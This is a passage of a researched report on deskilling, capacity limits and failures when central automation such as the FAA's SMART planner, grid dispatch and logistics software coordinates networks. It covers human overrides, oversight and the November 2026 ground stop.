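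The pilots did worse at navigating without the flight computer. Nearly all could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it, but they lost track of where they were and what came next. Seven of the 16 misplaced the point where they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the published heading afterwards. Only one pilot completed the exercise without any such error.

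The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them. Almost every pilot noticed something was wrong. But when one altimeter lagged, five pilots did not check it against the others, and all five left their assigned altitude. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 pilots came close enough to a stall to set off the warning, eight of them at least four times. The seven pilots who at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the rest. Casner and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

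Pilots whose thoughts wandered more often from the flight made more navigation errors, with a correlation of 0.56. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by following what the automation does. Poor navigation skills could also cause the wandering, since a pilot who has them may find the automation harder to follow. The experiment had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, and nobody had tested these 16 pilots earlier in their careers, so some of their errors may reflect skills that were never strong.

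These results fit poorly with EASA's expectation that people lose procedural skills before decision-making skills. However, EASA was concerned with people who had been away from work for months, while Casner and colleagues' pilots had kept flying but had let a computer navigate for years. The pilots' situation is closer to that of a controller who supervises an optimizer, and the skills they had trouble with are most of a controller's job.

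### Recent practice and total experience

Other experiments found larger losses in hand-flying. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, in *A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots*, compared 27 long-haul captains with 30 short-haul first officers, nearly all chosen at random. The captains had over four times as many flight hours but averaged only 3.4 landings in the previous month, compared with 16.6 for the first officers. Each pilot had to land by hand after the autopilot failed. Seven captains (26%) and two first officers (7%) exceeded the limits that pilots must stay within to keep their licenses.

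The captains were also 20 years older on average and flew a much heavier aircraft, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of practice. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected pilots in four groups: captains and first officers from short-haul and long-haul fleets. The type of fleet predicted performance best, and long-haul pilots did worse. Recent practice was a significantly stronger predictor than total flight experience or the time since flight school.

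Casner and colleagues and Haslbeck and colleagues disagree partly because they measured errors differently. Casner and colleagues counted a course error only when the needle reached the end of its scale, whereas Haslbeck and colleagues also measured small deviations. Casner and colleagues themselves described their pilots' hand-flying as somewhat rusty. An employer therefore cannot assume that a controller with 20 years of experience can still take over well after several years of mostly watching.

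### Doctors who work with AI

The pilots used conventional automation. The closest evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the doctor's screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers. After the centers introduced the software, doctors worked with or without it depending on the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction and in the three months after it.

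The share of examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed.

Poland also suspended its screening program at the same time, in January 2022, which freed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), the clinical AI researcher Venet Osmani suggests that the heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed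 their habits instead. Detection rates fell most at the centers where they had been highest, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

In a longer Norwegian trial, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues tracked 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost it (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2% of examinations in the three phases. The seven less experienced doctors did so in 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last.

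The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once people work without the software again. That would be reassuring for a planned return to manual work, but less so for a sudden failure, when people have no time to readjust. The trial also does not rule out a modest lasting loss, since its 95% confidence interval for experienced doctors includes odds of detection up to 24% lower.

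The Polish results also show how a test could overstate the benefit of AI. After the introduction of AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it, so the software appeared to help. But both rates were below the doctors' earlier 28.4%. A railway that alternates days with and without an optimizer could overestimate its benefit in the same way if dispatchers get worse at working alone, so it would also need a measurement from before it introduced the optimizer.

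### Controllers and grid operators

Direct tests of controllers are few and small. *Air Traffic Controller Competence Retention and Retention Modelling* (ten Hove, Tillema and Eaglestone, 2022) reports on five military controllers who were tested twice in a simulator, two to four months apart. Each handled heavy traffic and then had to guide an aircraft down by radar after the landing equipment failed. Their results did not clearly change, but five people are too few for a statistical comparison, and some had handled busy traffic at work between the sessions.

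Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues warn in *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control* that too much trust in AI can degrade controllers' skills over time, but they give no data.

The argument about grid operators relies on an analogy with pilots. Mussi and colleagues describe operators' work as detailed study and complex decisions, which depend more on experience than on fixed protocols. The skills involved resemble those that pilots had trouble with in Casner and colleagues' study, but the resemblance doesn't show how fast operators would lose them or whether yearly training would be enough to maintain them.

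### Training and currency rules

MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that soldiers must stay ready for some tasks they may never perform for real. Operators of automated systems face the same problem with manual skills. Vink, a former naval commander, describes one solution. The warships he served on typically held two fire exercises, a flood exercise and three sessions on technical breakdowns every week. This kind of training, called overlearning, continues well past the point where people can do the task. EASA cautions that it can make people complacent.

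Simulators allow such practice without risk to traffic, but their value depends on the exercises. The captains in Haslbeck and colleagues' experiment had four simulator events a year, but their latest sessions had covered executive decisions more than hand-flying. Casner and colleagues' results suggest that drills should include unfamiliar faults, without announcing which system has failed.

Scheduled manual operation gives people practice with real traffic but reduces capacity. If a sector handles 30 aircraft with automation and 15 without it, running it by hand for one hour in ten lowers its average capacity to 28.5, a loss of 5%. Managers could lose less capacity by scheduling those hours for quiet periods, but controllers would then get little practice with heavy traffic. The practice also has to use the skill it is meant to maintain. Casner and colleagues think hand-flying with the flight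 director on probably does too little to maintain a pilot's instrument scanning.

Currency rules set how recently someone must have done a job to keep doing it. European rules allow a controller to go at most 90 days without working the sectors covered by a license endorsement, and each unit sets a minimum number of hours that its controllers must work. In the United States, holders of a tower controller's certificate must have worked at their tower in at least three of the previous six months or show again that they are competent. During the pandemic, low traffic made it hard for some European controllers to complete their hours. EASA suggested shorter shifts so more controllers could stay current, and noted that instructors were losing practice too.

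Such rules were written for people who do the work themselves. If hours spent supervising an optimizer counted in full, a controller could meet the requirements without separating aircraft by hand. A rule for automated sectors would need to count manual hours separately and specify how much traffic they must include.

In North America, NERC's training standard, PER-005, requires grid organisations to list the real-time tasks that matter for reliability, train their operators in them, and verify at least once that each operator can do the assigned tasks. Organisations that control equipment whose overloading could cause cascading failures must also provide emergency training with a simulator or similar technology. Operators renew their certification every three years through continuing education. Because a single check cannot detect later skill loss, preventing it depends largely on what the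 continuing training contains.

NERC also requires a yearly drill for the loss of a control center's building or computer systems, in which staff move to backup facilities and run them for at least two hours. If the backup runs the same optimizer, staff can pass without planning by hand. A network that relied on an optimizer would therefore need a further drill with the optimizer unavailable at both sites.

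### How densely a sector can run

Training cannot prepare people to take over from automation if the network carries more traffic than any person could handle. Suppose automation raises a sector's traffic from 15 aircraft to 30, but even a well-practised controller can handle only 15. If the automation fails, 15 aircraft have to leave the sector before the controller can take over, and something else must keep all the aircraft apart until then.

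The time this takes can be estimated. Let N be the number of aircraft under automation, H the number a person can handle and T the minutes an aircraft takes to cross the sector. Neighboring sectors need d minutes to stop sending traffic. If aircraft are spread evenly along their routes, N(1 − t/T) of them remain t minutes after the inflow stops. The number falls to H after T(1 − H/N) minutes. The aircraft therefore need protection for

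s = d + T(1 − H/N)

With 30 aircraft, a limit of 15, a crossing time of 20 minutes and a delay of three minutes, s is 13 minutes. Solving for N gives the highest safe density for a given period of protection:

N = H/(1 − (s − d)/T)

| Minutes of protection after the failure | Most aircraft if a person can handle 15 | Most aircraft if a person can handle 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 10 |
| 8 | 20 | 13 |
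| 13 | 30 | 20 |

The last column could describe a controller who is out of practice, or one who has just arrived and is still working out where the aircraft are. With 13 minutes of protection, a drop in H from 15 to 10 lowers the safe density from 30 to 20. Skill and protection both limit how densely the sector can run. If the protection lasts no longer than it takes to stop the inflow, the automated sector can safely hold no more aircraft than a person can handle, so automation adds no capacity.

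An independent backup system could provide the protection. The optimizer's last plan could also provide it, if the optimizer always had to leave every aircraft on a path that would stay safe for the next 13 minutes. This requirement would extend NATS's rule that controllers must ensure separation to a longer period. It would use up some of the capacity gained from automation, because the plan would need wider margins for wind and for differences in how aircraft climb.

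A second controller could also take half the sector, if one were on duty with a working position. An organisation that had cut staff because of automation would not have that option and couldn't restore it quickly. CANSO's *Keeping ATCO skill levels optimised* describes controller training as a prolonged process.

The estimate assumes that neighboring sectors can accept the aircraft leaving the failed one. If one optimizer runs every sector and fails everywhere, the neighbors are overloaded too, and traffic falls only as aircraft land. The relevant T is then the length of a whole flight. If flights last 80 minutes, and departures stop at once while landings continue at the normal rate, traffic takes 40 minutes to halve. When a single sector fails, it takes 10 minutes after the inflow stops. A ground stop like the one in November 2026 keeps new aircraft out but does not help those already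 flying. A system that runs many sectors therefore needs a much longer period of protection than a single-sector system at the same density.

Similar limits apply to grids and logistics. Grid operators can reduce the load on a line by starting reserve plants or, as a last resort, disconnecting customers. If an optimizer keeps lines close to their limits by switching connections every few minutes, operators have less time to do either when it fails. Truck dispatchers have the easiest task because most trucks can stop safely and wait.

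### Whether to pay for human skill

Haslbeck and colleagues describe a pilot's manual skill as the last line of defense when all the automation fails. People can respond to situations that nobody programmed for, and Torsi and colleagues give the example of the crew that landed an Airbus on the Hudson River in 2009 after losing thrust. Supporters can also cite the study by Casner and colleagues, in which nearly all the pilots noticed the instrument faults without any alarm and most eventually diagnosed them.

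Opponents argue that people who rarely intervene will often do it badly, and will sometimes intervene when they shouldn't. They think spending the training money on automatic backups that work in different ways would improve safety more. They can cite the same pilots, 15 of whom came close to a stall, or Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its airspeed sensors iced up and the autopilot disconnected. Famous rescues and crashes cannot settle the question, because they don't show how often people help and how often they do harm.

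A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose the optimizer fails f times a year, the backup then fails with probability b, and the operator then fails with probability p. Operators also intervene needlessly g times a year, each time with probability q of causing an accident. Having an operator behind the backup prevents more accidents than it causes when

f × b × (1 − p) > g × q

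Suppose the optimizer fails twice a year, the backup fails 1% of the time and the operator fails 30% of the time. The operator then prevents 0.014 accidents a year. If the operator also intervenes needlessly ten times a year, with a 0.1% chance of causing an accident each time, that adds 0.010 accidents, so the operator helps slightly. With a better backup that fails only 0.5% of the time, the operator prevents 0.007 accidents and does more harm than good. But if the backup shares a fault with the optimizer and fails 10% of the time, the operator prevents 0.14. These numbers are invented, and no network seems to have published real ones.

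The rate of accidents in which all three fail is f × b × p, so halving the operator's failure rate prevents as many of them as halving the backup's. The better investment is the one that costs less, though neither is certain to work. The pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, and a second backup adds little if it can fail for the same reason as the first. Training has a further benefit if it also reduces needless interventions.

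Given the capacity calculation, a densely run sector has less choice about this. No amount of training lets one person separate 30 aircraft, so an automatic backup has to cover the first minutes. If the optimizer stays down for a day, people may have to run the reduced traffic long after the backup's planned 13 minutes. They would need to be good at reducing traffic quickly and then handling 15 aircraft by hand. These skills are narrower than matching the optimizer and should be easier to practise.

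## Measured results of central coordination in service

Organisations rarely introduce central coordination as an experiment, so most estimates of its savings depend on a guess about what would have happened without it. The estimates are strongest for power grids, where dozens of areas switched to central dispatch on different dates. They are much weaker for the most prominent new AI system, a US air traffic planning tool called SMART.

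### Central dispatch in US electricity markets

Until the late 1990s, a US utility typically chose which power plants ran in its own area and arranged trades with its neighbors. In 1996 the federal government began to move these choices to central auctions. Plant owners in many areas submit offers a day ahead, and a program picks the cheapest combination that meets demand. The American Economic Association's *Market failures vs. regulatory shortcomings* (2022) reports that 60 control areas made the change between 1999 and 2012, each overnight. The share of US generating capacity covered by auctions rose from 10% to about 60%.

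*Imperfect Markets versus Imperfect Regulation in US Electricity Generation* (Cicala, 2022) used the staggered dates to estimate what the change saved. The data covered hourly demand and each generator's costs, capacity and output. The method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in costs in areas that switched with the change over the same period in areas that did not. For example, if more expensive gas raises costs by 3% in an area that switches and by 8% elsewhere, the estimated saving from switching is about 5%, even though costs went up.

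Because the areas switched on many different dates, an outside event could distort the comparison only if similar events repeatedly coincided with the switch. If every area had switched on the same day, no one could have separated the effect of the switch from that of other events that year.

Cicala found that central auctions cut the cost of generating electricity by 5%, or $3 billion to $5 billion a year. Part of the saving came from using expensive plants less when cheaper ones were available, which reduced the cost of such choices by 16%. The rest came from trade between areas, which exchanged 25% more electricity and increased their gains from trade by 55%.

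Those two trade figures imply that the average gain per megawatt-hour traded rose by about 24% (1.55/1.25). Extra trades would normally be worth less than existing ones, because people make the best deals first. The auctions must therefore have produced valuable trades that utilities had missed, or moved trades to hours when they saved more.

The 5% saving is far below the 29% in the two-area example of joint dispatch, where the areas began with no trade. Real utilities already traded and mostly ran their cheaper plants first.

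The total saving is better established than its components. A working-paper version, Cicala (2017), also estimated the saving at $3 billion a year, but found that gains from trade rose by only 20%, with 10% more electricity traded. The direction of every effect is the same in both versions.

Before the auctions, each utility's engineers already centrally dispatched all the plants in their own area. The switch enlarged the area and introduced bidding, so the 5% measures both changes together. It also averages over very different starting points, which Cicala lists in a research brief as power pools, two-party trading and "smoke-filled rooms". None of these changes replaced people with AI. The auctions also left some knowledge with plant owners, where Hayek thought it belonged, because each owner decides what to offer and the center computes a plan from the offers.

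The savings were largest in months with mild weather, according to Cicala's 2017 research summary. This is probably because nearly every plant has to run on a very hot day, so a better choice among plants makes little difference. In spring many plants are idle, and the choice matters more. Since central dispatch seems to have saved the most when the grid had ample spare capacity, the estimate is weak evidence of how it performs under strain. The estimate also covers only generation costs, not changes in customers' bills or in how often outages occurred.

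### The western energy imbalance market

Much of the western United States kept its separate balancing authorities but added a central market, the Western Energy Imbalance Market, which the California Independent System Operator (CAISO) has run since November 2014. Each participating utility still makes its own plan for the day. CAISO's software then adjusts plant output across all participating areas, as often as every five minutes, to cover differences between the plans and actual demand.

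CAISO put the total savings at more than $5 billion by the end of 2023, including about $1.6 billion in that year. It calculates savings by comparing the actual cost with the estimated cost of a scenario in which each area covers its imbalances with its own plants and makes no further exchanges within the hour. This is a reasonable baseline, but CAISO both runs the market and calculates its benefits. The baseline also assumes that, without the market, utilities would have arranged none of the late trades by telephone. They probably would have arranged some, so the figure may be too high.

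The yearly savings also depend on fuel prices and on how many utilities take part. If the price of gas doubles, replacing a megawatt-hour from an inefficient gas plant with surplus solar power saves twice as much, even though the software has not improved.

Because joint planning can reduce slack, CAISO tests before each hour whether each area in the market has enough capacity and flexibility of its own. If an area fails, CAISO limits how much more it can import from the others. Without this rule, every utility would have a reason to hold fewer reserves and rely on its neighbors, and all of them could run short during the same heat wave. Each balancing authority also remains responsible for its own area's reliability, so it must be able to operate if the market software stops.

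### AI in live grid operation

These dispatch systems use conventional mathematical optimization, and grid operation has mostly used AI for the tasks around them. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported in October that utilities were using it to forecast demand and to decide which equipment to maintain first. Uneven results and outputs that nobody can audit were limiting wider use. One expert told Wilden that few utilities could retrace an AI system's inputs, actions and reasons afterwards.

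AI that only forecasts can still affect the whole network, because the central plan depends on the forecast. If the demand forecast is 2% too low in a region that needs 100,000 megawatts, even a perfect optimizer will plan for 2,000 megawatts too little, and reserves will have to cover the gap. Neighboring grids that use the same forecasting model could all run short at once.

Tools that advise control-room operators, such as GridOptions, are at an earlier stage. According to Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026), the US Department of Energy is funding more of them through the Genesis Mission, whose projects include tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. No large transmission grid is known to let a learned AI system dispatch plants or switch lines without an operator's approval. Measured savings from central dispatch are therefore not evidence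 about AI dispatch, though they indicate how much better coordination can save.

### How SMART works

A central AI planner called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) is now in daily use in American airspace. The FAA chose the startup Air Space Intelligence to build it and new software for the Command Center under a 12-year, $875 million contract.

The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), which announced the contract, describes the problem the two products are meant to solve. Traffic managers had limited ability to predict how the number and timing of flights would combine with bad weather or a closed runway, and they reacted to bottlenecks after they formed. The data they needed was in separate systems, so they often worked from many screens and spreadsheets.

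SMART combines about 200 data streams in one platform, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and the number of controllers on duty. It predicts where too many aircraft will arrive at once, then recommends changes to routes or departure times. The FAA wants to make many of these changes before departure, when a plane can easily wait at the gate or take a different route. Its fact sheet, *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)*, sets a goal of "zero delays at the start of the day".

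Some of the savings from SMART, the FAA's new AI system, are supposed to come from routing aircraft through gaps in storms. Ortutay and Funk (2026), in *Questions swirl around FAA's new SMART AI system*, explain that the FAA currently closes large rectangular blocks of airspace around bad weather. Storms have irregular shapes, often with gaps that aircraft could fly through, and SMART forecasts how the weather will develop so that managers can use them. But the clear airspace inside a closed block also provides slack. If a storm moves faster than forecast, a flight routed around the block has room to spare, while one routed through a gap quickly needs a new path, as does every aircraft behind it. A measure of average minutes saved would include the benefit of using the gaps on every good day, but would reflect the lost slack only on days when a gap closed.

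A team of FAA specialists near Washington studies SMART's output and sends proposals to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia, which passes them on to individual air traffic facilities. *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that local management then decides whether to act on them. Controllers remain responsible for separating aircraft throughout. SMART therefore optimizes traffic flow centrally, but people at three levels can stop a recommendation. Phillip Buckendorf, who heads Air Space Intelligence, told NPR that the AI does the computation and the human operators "make the decision".

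Michael McCormick, a former FAA airspace manager, told Ortutay and Funk that no other country has a comparable AI tool in service, though Eurocontrol is testing one.

### From a local trial to the whole country

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | The FAA and the Transportation Department announce SMART |
| June 22 | The FAA announces the contract with Air Space Intelligence |
| September 21 | Limited use begins around Washington's three main airports |
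| October 9 | More than two dozen lawmakers ask for a pause |
| October 13 | House Democrats ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine SMART |
| November 10 | The FAA extends SMART to all 22 en route centers |
| November 24 | 24 House Democrats ask for proof that the FAA validated it |

The expansion was faster than the FAA had first indicated. When the trial began, Daleo (2026) reported in *FAA's Rollout of SMART AI System Left Out ATC Union* that the agency planned to expand gradually across the country by 2027. The lawmakers who wrote in October understood that a 90-day evaluation would come before any national use, but November 10 was only day 50.

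By then, the FAA said, SMART had helped to reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel. In total, that is 30 hours of flying time and about 14,000 gallons over seven weeks, with three to four flights rerouted a day. The best result was 42 minutes saved on a flight from Tampa to Dallas. According to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which quotes a report by Ars Technica, the FAA also described a cargo flight into Dallas-Fort Worth but did not identify it. It may have been the same flight.

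These totals are small, but a national system would not need a very large effect to pay for itself. The contract costs about $73 million a year, and US airlines estimate that operating an aircraft costs roughly $100 a minute, so the system would have to save about 2,000 minutes a day. It could do that by saving 10 minutes on each of 200 flights, out of the more than 44,000 that the FAA handles daily.

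More seriously, the FAA reported no comparison group. Airline dispatchers and Command Center staff already rerouted flights around storms before SMART existed, and some of the 180 flights might have received the same route, or one nearly as good, without it. The figure also leaves out effects on other flights. If a rerouted plane saves 10 minutes but its place in the landing queue delays two others by three minutes each, the net saving is only four minutes. The average also covers only flights that SMART "helped", so it excludes recommendations that turned out badly, unless the FAA counted those as well.

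A staggered introduction, like the one Cicala studied, could have helped analysts answer these questions. The FAA had begun one by extending SMART from the Washington center to those in Atlanta, Jacksonville and Miami. Every center has had the tool since November 10, but analysts could still compare delays at those four centers with delays at the other 18 in the weeks before that date. Flights cross from one center to another, which would blur the difference.

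The FAA could still test SMART another way, by having the specialists record its recommendations for a region on randomly chosen days without sending them on. It would then compare total delay for all flights in that region on those days with total delay on the other days. The test would have to run for months, since the weather probably changes delays far more from day to day than SMART does.

### The right to refuse a recommendation

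Accounts differ on who at a local facility can reject SMART's advice. Ryan says it is up to local management. Klawans (2026), in *Concerns fly as AI is integrated into air traffic control*, quotes a New York Times report that controllers themselves can "heed or ignore" it. The difference matters if a manager accepts a plan that a controller in the sector thinks is bad. In their October 9 letter, published by the Office of Rep. Ocasio-Cortez (2026), lawmakers asked whether controllers can override a recommendation their managers have accepted, and whether anyone records such overrides.

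The benefit of having three levels of review instead of one depends on whether the reviewers judge independently. Suppose each level misses 40% of bad recommendations. If their errors are independent, about 6% get past all three. If the Command Center and the local facility assume that the specialists have already checked, the share that gets through stays near 40%. The local facility is most likely to add new information, because its managers may know of a broken radio or an inexperienced shift that the data streams do not include.

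A right to refuse also depends on whether people can use it without being punished. According to a Senate Commerce Committee hearing transcript (2026), a senator relayed a whistleblower's complaint from the facility that handles approaches to Washington's airports. It concerned Time-Based Flow Management, an older tool that helps controllers put arriving aircraft in sequence. The whistleblower alleged that FAA leaders had told controllers to use the tool at all times, even when they judged it unsafe because of bad weather or complex traffic. The whistleblower reported being removed from duty and facing retaliation after objecting. This is one person's allegation, and it does not concern SMART. If it is true, though, controllers there risked retaliation for using discretion they formally had.

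Congress has since received similar reports about SMART. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the November 24 letter raised the possibility of retaliation against FAA employees who had questioned how fast the agency was deploying SMART.

### Objections from lawmakers and controllers

The lawmakers complain mainly that they have seen no proof of testing. In October they asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety assessment, whether it had skipped any review steps to meet the September launch date, and how SMART performs in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. In the November letter, they said that Congress still had no "substantive information" showing proper validation, and asked what would keep air traffic control running if the software failed. They set a November 30 deadline for a reply.

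The October letter said that frontline staff had heard of the launch only days ahead, or not at all, and so had no time to learn how the tool fits into their work. It also cited research on automation bias and warned that overworked controllers might rely too much on the tool's recommendations. Experiments support that concern in general, but nobody has published a test of how FAA staff respond when SMART is wrong.

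In their request for an audit, the lawmakers raised a different risk, that the AI might "hallucinate safety-critical information". Hallucination is best known from language models, which can state invented facts fluently. Whether the risk applies to SMART depends on what kind of models it uses, which the lawmakers also asked the FAA to disclose. A model that predicts traffic from numerical data can also be badly wrong, but its errors look different and require different tests.

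The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, told Daleo that it had no part in designing, testing or introducing SMART. Its president, Nick Daniels, has described the tool as advance planning and said that humans will still separate aircraft, so the union objects less to machines taking over than to being left out. Controllers are most likely to know which plausible-looking routes cause trouble in practice. Hurt (2026), in *Union says don't forget controllers in air traffic revamp*, quotes Daniels as saying that "when the equipment fails, the air traffic controllers never do". The union has also pressed for attention to staffing.

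Airlines had a larger role, and their trade association welcomed the contract in June, but the October letter quotes airline officials as saying the tool was not yet "ready to immediately transform flight operations". Mike O'Donnell, a former senior FAA official, told Ortutay and Funk that AI of this kind is useful with proper guardrails. He added that the agency needs a way to verify its output and that proving the technology will take a while.

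Graham (2026) reports in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* that Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, an early sceptic, said a conversation with the FAA's administrator had eased some of his worries. The FAA's strongest argument is that SMART only advises and does not feed information directly into the air traffic control system. The FAA cited this when it ruled out SMART as a cause of the nationwide ground stop on November 13, which official accounts trace to network equipment. The separation limits the harm if the SMART software crashes, but it gives less protection against a bad recommendation that people accept, because they would then act on it.

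### When people override logistics software

Logistics companies have used central planning software for longer. UPS engineers reported in *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) that, by the company's own estimates, their routing system, ORION, saves $300 million to $400 million a year by shortening drivers' routes. Some logistics companies have also measured what happens when employees depart from the software's plans.

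Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts, where merchants could override software's recommendations about what to stock. On average, their overrides reduced profitability by nearly 6%.

The average combined gains and losses, because the overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but lowered them on mature and declining products. A new part has a short sales history, so the software has little to learn from, while a merchant may know that a popular car model is just reaching the age at which that part wears out. For an old part, the software has years of data, and the merchant's impression adds mostly noise. The retailer would earn more by allowing overrides only on growing products than by allowing all of them or none.

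Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied packers in the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba. The workers received instructions from an algorithm on which box to use and how to arrange the items in it. They did not follow the instructions for 5.8% of packages, and on the whole this made packing slower.

Some departures from the algorithm's instructions were improvements. A worker who can see that a coat folds flat may fit an order into a smaller box than the algorithm chose from the listed dimensions. Other departures happened because the instructions were too hard to follow. The algorithm tried to fill each box as fully as possible, and a worker who could not get everything in had to stop and fetch a larger one.

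The researchers responded by training a model to predict which packages workers would move to larger boxes, then adjusting the algorithm's instructions for those packages in advance. In an experiment that randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm, the new one reduced the share of targeted packages that workers moved to a larger box from 29.5% to 23.8%, and cut their average packing time by 4.5%. The old plan made optimal use of the boxes but did not account for how workers packed them. The workers' overrides were useful data because they followed a pattern that showed where the plan was too tight.

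A third body of evidence comes from demand forecasts. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies where planners could adjust the software's figures. In three of the companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Planners usually need a definite reason, such as a coming promotion, to make a large change, but may make a small one just because they feel they should do something. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones, which suggests wishful thinking about sales.

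| Setting | Overrides that tended to help | Overrides that tended to cost money or accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stocking car parts | Growing products with little data | Mature and declining products |
| Packing orders | Worker could see a better fit | Instructions were hard to carry out |
| Forecasting demand | Large or downward changes | Small or upward changes |

In all three settings, people helped when they had information that the software lacked. This fits the laboratory finding that a person improves on a machine mainly at tasks where the person alone does better than the machine. Managers can use this result by asking for a reason with each override and checking later which reasons were good.

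The results transfer only partly to airspace and grids. A poor stocking decision loses a little money and shows up in the sales figures within weeks. A control-room operator may override a plan to prevent an accident, and if no accident follows, it is hard to tell from the records whether the override prevented one or only caused delay. Scoring operators on the average result of their overrides would discourage cautious overrides.

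### How long a record is needed to detect rare losses

Packing times and fuel costs are measured thousands of times a day, so even a small average gain is soon detectable. Large failures are too rare for a change in their rate to be detected as quickly. Suppose central dispatch saves $4 billion a year and a region-wide blackout would cost $50 billion. If central dispatch also caused an additional 0.08 blackouts a year, their cost would cancel the savings. If the earlier rate was one blackout every 50 years, this increase would raise it to one every 10 years.

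An analyst with 13 years of records, about as long as the period Cicala studied, could easily miss such a change. The chance of seeing no blackout in that time is 77% at the old rate and 27% at the new one. A record with one blackout or none would therefore be weak evidence of whether the savings were real.

SMART's trial was far shorter. Even if it caused no serious problem in 50 days, that would rule out with 95% confidence only problems more frequent than about once every 17 days.

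Operators can learn faster by measuring the conditions that lead to large failures. A grid operator can record how much reserve it had left each hour and how close its lines were to their limits. If costs fall by 5% while the usual reserve falls by a third, some of the saving has come from running with less reserve. For SMART, the FAA could record how many aircraft it sends through gaps in storms, how often those gaps close early, and which recommendations local staff reject and why. The lawmakers asked in October whether the FAA tracks rejected recommendations in its traffic management log or a similar system.

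## Investigations of failures at a central point

Large failures are too rare to learn much about from service data, but investigators can reconstruct individual ones and ask the same questions of each: what the affected parts shared, why the backup did not help, what local operators did and how long recovery took. Four recent cases involve a communications network, a flight-planning system, an airline's crew scheduling and a fleet of driverless taxis. The first three involved ordinary software and network equipment. In the fourth, AI drove the cars, but the bottleneck was human staff. None of the four began with a bad plan from an AI optimizer.

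### The US ground stop of November 2026

On November 13, 2026, a technician installed a new router in El Dorado, Arkansas, as part of a long program to move the FAA's network from copper wire to optical fiber. According to CP24's *Cause of U.S. flight systems failure identified, contractor says* (2026), such routers help carry radio signals between controllers and the antennas used to communicate with pilots.

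FAA administrator Bryan Bedford gave Congress the most detailed official account on December 1. MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026) reports that technicians first tried and failed to install the router on October 21. On the second visit, the router still had trouble joining the network because of a flaw in the fiber line, and Bedford said the technician "ultimately forced it through". The router then set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line, and the flood spread through the network. The FAA had earlier put the rate at 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. That rate is low for modern equipment, but it overloaded older parts of the network.

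Controllers at 17 of the 22 en route centers, which direct high-altitude traffic, began to report intermittent radar and radio, at times on both their primary and backup lines. A second line protects a center if someone cuts the first, but it gives little protection against a flood that can travel along both. According to Bedford, this flood started on a backup line.

Controllers could report the symptoms but could not repair the network, so the FAA reduced traffic by stopping departures nationwide. FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* dates the start of the problem to about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time and describes the stop as a precaution. Traffic resumed at 8:15 p.m., according to Hanson's *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* (2026). Delays and cancellations lasted three days and disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers, according to The Straits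 Times' *L3Harris blames router incompatibility in US ground stop* (2026). Central authority was useful here because one order could keep aircraft on the ground across the country. It would probably have taken longer for twenty-two centers to agree on a stop by telephone over a failing network.

The cause is still in dispute. The FAA's network contractor, L3Harris (2026), blames an incompatibility between two types of router, which a recent switch from copper to fiber made worse, and has asked the manufacturer for a software change. Burke (2026), in *L3Harris Technologies*, reports that the equipment maker HPE denies that its device failed and says it worked "exactly as it was configured". HPE also says it does not make the router that needs the change. ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026) calls Bedford's explanation a preliminary root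 cause.

The contractor, the equipment maker and the Transportation Secretary all have something at stake. The two companies could lose business, and the Secretary nearly doubled the request for FAA funding, to $50 billion, after the outage. The failure began with new equipment, during an upgrade meant to make the network more reliable. Officials have stressed the network's age, and the parts that then failed were older ones.

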